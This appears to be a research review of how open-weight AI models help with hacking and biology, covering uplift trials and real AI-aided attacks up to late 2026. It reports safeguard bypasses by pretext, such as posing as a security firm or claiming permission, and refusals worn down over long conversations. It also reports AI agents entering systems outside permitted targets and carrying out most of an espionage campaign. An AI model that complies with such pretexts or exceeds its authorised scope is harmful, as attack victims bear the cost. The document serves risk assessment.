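Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability between open-weight models and the frontier at about three months in October 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka's figure for December is again about three months, although the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The general lag has therefore hardly changed in a year. By AISI's estimates, the lag in cyber ability did shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later estimate gives little reason to expect it to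 keep shrinking.

It's also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch's figures suggest that they are, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Public tests can overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote.

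Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by time horizon, roughly the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model can manage. The Decoder reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months as well. If *L* is the lag and *D* the doubling time, open-weight models can manage tasks this long, as a fraction of what closed models can manage:

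2^(−*L*/*D*)

When both are 5.7 months, the fraction is one half. A lag of four months would make it 61%, and a lag of seven months would make it 43%. So the disagreement over the lag makes only a modest difference to what an attacker can do on a given day, though three extra months could matter a great deal to a hospital that is still updating its software.

An attacker's budget for running the model can matter more than the lag. In the same study, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it was allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. At the usual rate of progress, that gain would have taken about ten months. However, GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and extra tokens might help a weaker one less. GLM-5.2 still stalled at around step 11 when allowed 100 million tokens.

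All these estimates start from models that somebody outside the developer could test. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them, and any defenders they shared the models with, more time to prepare. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

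### Testers and attackers get different models

CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary accounts have those filters on. The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore smaller for an attacker than the test scores suggest, and a weaker model may be more useful to an attacker if the stronger one refuses to help.

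Open-weight models refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's set of 30, but none of ten requests to build an exploit that didn't state a malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, so this isn't a neutral comparison, but the British and American agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

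There is less public evidence about biology, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI did not score accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as highly as a correct one.

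### Attacking Firefox for $1,000

Epoch AI tried an open-weight model on Firefox, a browser that about 200 million people use. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixes a security flaw, the fix appears in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out what the flaw was and attack people who don't have the update yet.

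In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded with all six, each time producing a web page that, once opened in Firefox, copied a file from the user's computer and sent it to the attacker without any further click. The same method could steal saved passwords. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked it.

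The price is far below the $500,000 in RAND's browser example, but a state could reuse that exploit. GLM-5.3's exploits would start to lose value as soon as the next Firefox update arrived, and those updates now come every week.

The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the browser's surroundings for the model to practise on. That is over ten times RAND's budget for a lone professional (OC2). An attacker might skip many of the experiments or copy someone else's set-up, as later attackers copied the Mirai code. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they are AI researchers, and they did not test whether beginners could build the set-up themselves.

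Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too. To attack the latest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the flaw from the patch gap with a second, unpublished one. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attempt should be harder. A better model might still succeed against either browser.

Closed models had done similar work a few months earlier. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's team thought one person could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Epoch has not tested whether an open-weight model can do the same with Windows.

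Anthropic points out that a real attacker also has to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. In the Firefox attack, the attacker would have to persuade people to visit a web page, or break into a site they already visit, during the few days before they update. The attacker must then turn stolen files and passwords into money without getting caught. Models may help with some of these steps, but the cost per target includes more than the price of the exploit.

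### What a home computer can run

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI ran these cyber tests on the strongest open-weight models, which need data-centre hardware, and did not test any model that fits on a gaming computer. The best evidence about home hardware is older and concerns general ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

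If the same rule held for hacking today, a good gaming computer in December 2026 could do about as well as the best closed models of December 2025. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network. But a small model that matches an older frontier model on short questions may not match it in a long attack, where small differences in reliability add up. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and cannot retry, it will finish 19% of its runs. At 90% per step, it will finish only 3%. Real agents can retry many steps, so they would do better, but the weaker model would still fall further behind as the attack got longer.

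Home computers are also slow. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a graphics card would need 23 days to write 100 million tokens. Many of an agent's tokens are ones it reads, which is faster than writing, so a run might take days instead of weeks. Even then, the patch gap could close before the run finished.

A hosted V4-Pro can do the same amount of work for $1.19, so saving money is not much of a reason to use a home computer. Privacy is a better reason, but a low-resource attacker who insists on it probably has to accept a weaker model. That matters less for writing scam emails, as in Puri's simulations, than for breaking into a company's network.

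## How much does AI help novices do dangerous work?

Most tests of open-weight models measure what a model can do by itself. A novice who wants to grow a virus still has to understand the model's advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand. Researchers test the person and model together in uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with similar people who don't.

In studies so far, how much AI helps novices depends heavily on the kind of work. Models help them a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but only modestly, if at all, with lab work. In hacking exercises, chatbots gave novices little clear help in 2025, but by April 2026 AI agents could complete the same exercises almost without human help.

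### How an uplift trial works

Trials differ in whom they count as a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, its participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science but could not have finished a degree in it. That is slightly less training than the science graduate in Anthropic's threshold has.

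The researchers then randomly assign people to a group with AI or a control group without it, which normally has the ordinary internet. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so Hong's team blocked those summaries. It also blocked email and messaging apps, which participants might have used to ask a knowledgeable friend.

The team should also define success before seeing any results. In a laboratory, success can be a measurement, such as the share of cells still alive. In a planning exercise, experts read the plans and estimate whether they would work, ideally without knowing which participants had access to an AI model.

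A written plan is weaker evidence than completed laboratory work because it doesn't show whether the writer could carry it out. Graders can catch a wrong step, but they can't see poor technique or a contaminated dish. Much of the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked would never appear in a plan. Models also change how people write. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial of computer-based biology, found that people with models gave longer answers with more step-by-step lists. That style might impress some graders or reveal who had help.

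Early evidence came mostly from written plans. In 2024 RAND compared teams planning a biological attack with and without AI models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference between their plans. Those models are now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions to learn five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The novices worked with a harmless virus. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, while the other 76 novices had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which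 materials to choose from the stockroom.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. So few people succeeded that the trial could not measure the effect precisely, and the success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect on finishing the work but weak evidence against a modest one.

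The models look somewhat more helpful when partial progress is counted. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in keeping human cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

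The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling pieces of DNA. For that task, people with models requested the right materials no more often than people without them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what good technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

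The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the control group managed it without a mentor or an AI model. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than people often assume, at least for those who can practise five days a week in a good laboratory. This supports the view that much tacit knowledge consists of small tips, but the low completion rate for the whole sequence supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the barrier is high.

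The trial left out several problems that a real attacker would face. The novices had a stocked laboratory and didn't need to buy equipment or hide what they were doing. They also practised the steps separately and never had to join them into one project. On the other hand, the models in the trial date from mid-2025, and a determined attacker might practise for longer than its eight weeks. Hong and colleagues report that other hands-on studies are few and were either very small or short. One is Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

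### Biology without the bench

The gains were much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang's team, mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a 13-hour limit. The problems included questions about laboratory methods and designing DNA fragments on a computer. The novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI models.

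The main result, that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate", appears to be an odds ratio, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5, which is still a large effect. However, ten people from non-science backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight problem sets, so the result depends more on those ten than one would expect with a total of 57 people.

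On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, compared with 10% for the control group and 31% for experts who had the internet but no AI. On a general test of molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models. On most of the tests, the best models scored higher alone than when novices used them, presumably because the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

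On one set of problems, the model group did no better than the control group, scoring 53% against 58%. Both groups had been given the scientific paper behind the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search for it, which is where a model might have helped most. The result is also less reliable because part of the instructions was left out and models sometimes refused to help.

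The laboratory trial used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference between the results. A more likely reason is that a correct answer completes a computer-based task, whereas in a laboratory somebody still has to act on it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws a similar contrast. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong's team found no clear sign of this in cell culture, but their trial would probably have missed a small difference.

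### Developers' trials of weapon planning

The largest trial, run by Amazon with Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants, each assigned to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It used an unnamed, then-unreleased model. In all but the nuclear scenario, the imagined attacker was one person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. That budget is between those of RAND's amateur (OC1) and lone professional (OC2). Experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

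Some participants had the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it on a second day. Amazon counted uplift as material only if the plans written with the model and the revised plans each scored better than the plans written without it, by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the rating scale. Requiring both is useful because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the second-day improvement may have come from the extra time.

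Only radiological plans, which involve spreading radioactive material, met the standard. Even in the most pessimistic average rating, their chance of causing mass casualties was 21%, compared with 2.6% for the biological plans. Experts judged the model's teaching at least as good as an expert's in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, but neither domain showed material uplift, so good instruction did not reliably produce much better plans. Amazon then trained the model to resist the dangerous radiological requests and strengthened its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

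The percentages are experts' guesses about attacks nobody attempted, and companies have an interest in how trials of their own products turn out. Amazon's result, though, was unfavorable to its own model and led to changes.

Anthropic's earlier trials were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues cite 8 to 10 participants as an example of the size of previous uplift studies. Anthropic's trials still showed notable uplift in plans for acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Mythos Preview, one on writing virology protocols and one on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the part of the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests) that covers these trials, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none was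 complete. In the catastrophe trial, no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of two open-weight models, Reflection's own Beam and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Twenty people without a science background, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a pandemic virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Most people in both groups scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average falls to 1.1.

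Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros support this conclusion for a typical novice, since someone who scores zero with a model can't have gained anything on that scale. They are less reassuring about rare successes, which matter most if many people try. The trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the person who scored 56 could have done as well with a search engine.

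### Novices and hacking

Fewer trials have tested novices at hacking. The main one is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), and RAND carried it out for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

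Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. The novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

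These results were soon outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using two of Anthropic's 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process hung. In the earlier trial, participants with chatbots had up to eight hours for the harder challenges and still almost never succeeded.

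Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible for these exercises, but the team did not test it with new novices. The targets also had no defender who might notice the attack. The comparison still shows a weakness in chatbot trials. A chatbot's user has to type the commands and understand the errors, so the user's lack of skill limits the result. An agent does both, so the user mainly has to choose a target and approve the next step.

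*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people working with an AI agent can still get further than the agent alone. Forty people, matched in pairs by experience, tested the security of a simulated company network for eight hours. One member of each pair had an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and the other had no AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The agent alone found many flaws in the outer part of the network but never got into the internal network.

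In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher, although the best individual score came from someone without it. The extra AI cost was about 5% of each participant's fee, or roughly $7.50. This is the clearest evidence of uplift from an open-weight model, but it applies more to people who already have some skill, because the participants were not recruited as novices and all 40 broke into the outer part.

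People with AI also went outside the permitted targets in 15 cases out of 20, compared with two for people without it. Those limits wouldn't apply to a criminal, but an agent that enters systems its user didn't choose might also attract attention.

It is unclear whether agents help beginners more than experts. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking contest. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled teams did worse. RAND's chatbot trial found weak evidence of the opposite. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in other ways.

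### Why a harmful answer is not uplift

Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 pilot tested how often models help with terrorist requests, which is easier to measure than uplift. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on its list. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley, writes in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that about a third of the responses gave real assistance with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

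The testers asked each question once and did not follow up, argue with a refusal or try a jailbreak. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research, even though the technical content was the same. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

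Hadley treats all these figures as lower bounds because real users can keep trying. That is reasonable for measuring how willing models are to give harmful answers. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) reports that testers at the company Alice wore down a model's refusals over a 54-page conversation about biological weapons. But the share of harmful answers is not a lower bound on how much better a person would do with a model than without one.

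The pilot used web search results as a baseline for the answers, but it did not compare how people performed. A novice might misread a correct answer or miss an error in a persuasive one. The answer might also help with a step that wasn't holding the novice back. In Zhang's trial, models often did better alone than novices did using them, so even an expert-level answer can lose much of its value when a novice has to use it. A refusal doesn't prove safety either, since the user could switch to another model. The pilot is most useful for comparing the safeguards of different models.

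### Where skill is still the obstacle

| Work | People | Models | Result with AI | Result without AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | 153 | Closed, mid-2025 | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished | True ratio could be 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Biology on a computer | 57 | Mainly closed, 2025 | Just over 17% correct | About 5% correct | Odds ratio from 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Weapon plans in four domains | 527 | One unreleased frontier model | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Baseline for each domain | Relies on experts' estimates |
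| Plan to recreate a virus | 20 | Two open-weight, 2026 | Average scores of 0.4 and 6.6 | No such group | One person produced most of the score |
| Hacking with chatbots | 157 | Closed, 2025 | Novices 18 points higher on the easiest attack | Baseline | Mostly not statistically significant |
| Hacking with an agent | 40, not recruited as novices | One open-weight, 2026 | 65% got inside the network | 15% got inside | One simulated network |

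Models seem to make up for missing skill most fully when the whole task is digital. A hacking agent gets feedback within seconds on whether a command worked, and it can easily try again. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a step failed, and the model has no image of the dish unless the user uploads a photo. In Hong's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

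The next obstacle is lack of practice, which limited the novices at the bench even though they had all the equipment they needed. A better model might help users learn faster, particularly if it stopped recommending the wrong DNA, but they would still need somewhere to work and weeks to repeat the steps.

The trials provide almost no evidence on whether AI helps novices get materials. Hong's team supplied the materials, and Amazon's participants only wrote down how they would obtain them. This gap matters most for radiological weapons, the one domain where Amazon found meaningful uplift. Someone with a better plan still has to get radioactive material, and controls on that material work the same way whichever model wrote the plan. Hacking has no equivalent barrier, because the attacker needs only a computer and a target connected to the internet.

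### Would a weaker model help as much?

Testing the model assumption, that only frontier models add substantially to what an attacker can do, requires trials that compare frontier models with weaker ones. None of the trials in this section randomly gave some novices a closed frontier model and others an open-weight one, and none used a small model on a home computer.

Anthropic's virology trials come closest to comparing stronger and weaker models. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, versus 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*. The strongest model did best, which fits the assumption. But Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one failure may be noise. All three models are also closed.

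Yu's trial is evidence against the assumption that only frontier models help much with hacking. An open-weight model that cost a few dollars to run helped people get much further into a network. A frontier model might have helped even more, but the gain from the open-weight model would still matter. We don't yet know whether the same model would help real beginners as much.

Biology is harder to judge. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on a 2026 version of the human pathogens test from Zhang's trial, and all of them scored at least 48%. On their own, the models in Zhang's trial averaged 41% on the version they took. The two versions may not be equally hard, but open-weight models are probably now accurate enough to give novices much of the help that Zhang measured. In a separate test, ten of the 13 refused at most 36% of high-risk biological requests.

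Laboratory work is different because no model, frontier or otherwise, has yet clearly helped novices finish it. A trial could test the model assumption directly by giving one group a frontier model, another an open-weight model and a third only the internet. If success rates were similar to those in Hong's laboratory, the trial would need well over a thousand people to detect even a doubling of the success rate.

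## Who has used AI in real attacks, and how much harm followed?

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the broadest public record of AI-aided hacking. As of its 17 November 2026 update, it listed 289 attacks since January 2023. It draws on reports by AI companies, security firms, governments and journalists, and includes any cyberattack in which one of them states or credibly suspects that the attacker used AI. The attacks therefore range from a faked call from a chief executive to a break-in by a team of AI agents.

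### What 289 reports can show

Each attack on the list has a grade for the evidence that AI was involved. For the 146 "confirmed" attacks, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was involved and has direct evidence, such as the company's logs or prompts recovered from the attacker. For the 110 graded "strong", a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces such as code that looks machine-written. The 33 "suspected" attacks rest on thin or second-hand evidence, or on the attacker's own claim.

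The grades don't measure harm, or even whether an attack succeeded. For example, one confirmed entry is a 2024 attempt to deceive the password company LastPass by imitating its chief executive's voice.

The website also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. The AI assisted a person in 197 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. It did some or all of the attack work itself in none of the 27 reported cases in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026.

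These are counts of published reports, so part of the rise may come from security firms looking harder for AI. Closer scrutiny is a less convincing explanation for the growing share of attacks in which AI does the work, although a firm selling security products has more reason to publicise an autonomous attack than another machine-written email. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. For 31, the only source is an incident database, and some database entries are themselves machine-written. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) is labelled "AI generated".

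Miessler (2026), the security writer behind the website, warns in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that it has missed some attacks and got others wrong. Miessler also tracks 154 free tools that let AI agents attack computers. Fourteen have turned up in real attacks, and seven in confirmed breaches. Attackers may have ignored the other 140, or used some without anyone noticing.

### What attackers ask models to do

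Programs such as Claude Code and Gemini save a log of the user's prompts. Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, collected such logs from attackers' machines. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Beginners got malicious programs that more or less worked, but they couldn't improve them. Experts used AI for much harder jobs, including automated searches for unknown software flaws, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

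One person in the logs knew the bulk email business well but was a weak programmer. This person had AI build a system to test tens of millions of email addresses by sending real messages, and sometimes gave it instructions as brief as "u do it". The system ran, but a fault in how it identified the sender persisted throughout the logs, and Gmail began to restrict the messages. AI spent much of the project fixing problems caused by its earlier changes.

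A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on a known software flaw into tools for stealing passwords and source code. The target list contained 9,180 internet addresses, but the stolen files came from only 54 targets, about 0.6% of that number. The attacker also recorded 138 working logins for bulk email services in their notes. Biasini rates this person as a beginner or intermediate programmer who was better at running an attack than at writing the software for it.

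A third attacker had hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. The attacker often asked AI to manage servers and fix code, but nothing in the conversations directly links AI to the mining. Any record of AI-aided attacks has this problem, because evidence that an attacker uses AI doesn't prove that a particular attack depended on it.

The models' safeguards stopped few of these people. Most claimed to have permission, and the models complied. When one model refused a request, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which fulfilled it.

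*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) seems to disagree with Talos about skill. It studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking. Each account received a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

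Both findings could be right, because Anthropic mostly sees what people ask Claude to do, while Talos could often see whether the result worked. A beginner can ask an agent to search a hospital's network for passwords as easily as an expert can, and may get a high risk score even if the agent finds none. Anthropic's study is therefore good evidence that less skilled attackers are attempting more ambitious attacks, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

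### Eight cases and their known harm

The cases in this table cover a range of attackers, so they aren't a representative sample.

| Case | Attacker's resources | Model | AI's role | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against Arup, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Faked colleagues on a video call | About $25 million stolen |
| Kaikatsu Frontier, Japan, 2025 | A teenager | Not established | Suspected help with a program | A breach, of unclear extent |
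| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | One person | Claude (closed) | Did much of the work of a criminal team | Personal and medical data stolen; ransoms of up to half a million dollars demanded |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | State-sponsored group | Claude (closed) | 80–90% of the work | Government and infrastructure targets breached |
| FortiGate break-ins, 2026 | One person or a small group, with limited skill | At least two commercial models | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Over 600 devices breached; passwords stolen |
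| Password theft seen by Talos, 2026 | One operator of moderate skill | Undisclosed | Helped to write the tools | Data stolen from 54 targets |
| Attacks on 1,200 websites with Cairn, 2026 | One hacker, $5,000 for AI | DeepSeek and Claude | Ran the attacks | About 100 companies breached |
| Attacks on South Korean financial firms with Artex, 2026 | Unknown | Not stated | Automated several stages | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |

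Of these cases, only the fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, has a firm figure for money lost. An employee in Hong Kong transferred the money after joining a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. In most of the other cases the known harm is stolen data, which may eventually cost the victims a lot or almost nothing.

Anthropic reported the extortion case in August 2025. One person used Claude Code against 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, then threatened to publish the stolen data. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, says the ransom demands ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to $500,000. There is no public total for what the victims paid. Even if all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, far below the $1 billion threshold for the upper tier of harm.

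HiddenLayer calls the attack the first documented campaign driven fully by AI. Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that the company believes works for the Chinese state. Which campaign counts as the first depends heavily on how much human involvement each writer allows. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and directed the final copying of data.

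The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

This group presumably had far more money and staff than the extortionist, but it used the same commercial model and added open-source hacking tools that anyone can download. Guru and colleagues found that the group's 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. They attribute the group's success to the software its members built around Claude, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions.

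An attacker with much less skill broke into FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks, in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking person or small group. The attacker got in through weak passwords where the owner required no second proof of identity, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. Amazon found the attacker's plans and tools on a publicly readable server.

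In some organisations the attacker then stole every password in the central directory and looked for the backups, which criminals often do before locking a victim's files for ransom. Amazon doesn't report that any ransom attack followed. When a target was well protected or the AI's instructions didn't fit the circumstances, the attacker usually failed and moved on. AI let the attacker do the work of a larger team but provided little expert judgement, much as in Talos's logs. Amazon thinks an operation this large would previously have needed more people with more skill.

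The Japanese cases are the weakest evidence in the dataset about young or unskilled attackers. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists two from early 2025, at the internet café operator Kaikatsu Frontier and the phone company Rakuten Mobile. In each, teenagers allegedly used AI to help with a program. Both cases are graded only "suspected", so they are plausible but unproven examples of AI helping teenagers. Teenagers in Lapsus$ were breaking into large companies before such help existed.

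### Free attack tools in late 2026

By August 2026, attackers could download software that did some of what the state-sponsored group had built its own tools to do. Artex and Cairn, for example, are free tools for testing a network's security. The user chooses a target and a goal, and a team of AI agents plans the attack, tries it and adjusts when something fails.

The hacker behind the Cairn attacks in the table began on 25 September. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) lists the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins among the victims. The $5,000 spent on AI is within the budget of RAND's lone professional (OC2), and the hacker's carelessness with the control panels suggests less skill than that level assumes. But breaking into a company can mean anything from reading one file to taking over the network, and no one has published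 an estimate of what these break-ins cost the victims.

Artex spread even faster. The FBI wrote in an alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. Some attackers went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours. Besides the South Korean thefts, the alert describes an attack on a backup service that led to login attempts on more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The FBI doesn't report how many succeeded.

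Attackers with very different resources use AI hacking tools. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and that Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn against at least 19. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese spies using the tools. Amazon caught hackers using Artex to steal access to other people's AI accounts, which let them power more attacks without paying for the AI.

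Artex's developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for the crimes and took the original code offline in October. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that other people had already made copies and that a commercial version remained on sale. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the developer removed the code. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers. Other people kept using and adapting the public code, as happened with Mirai.

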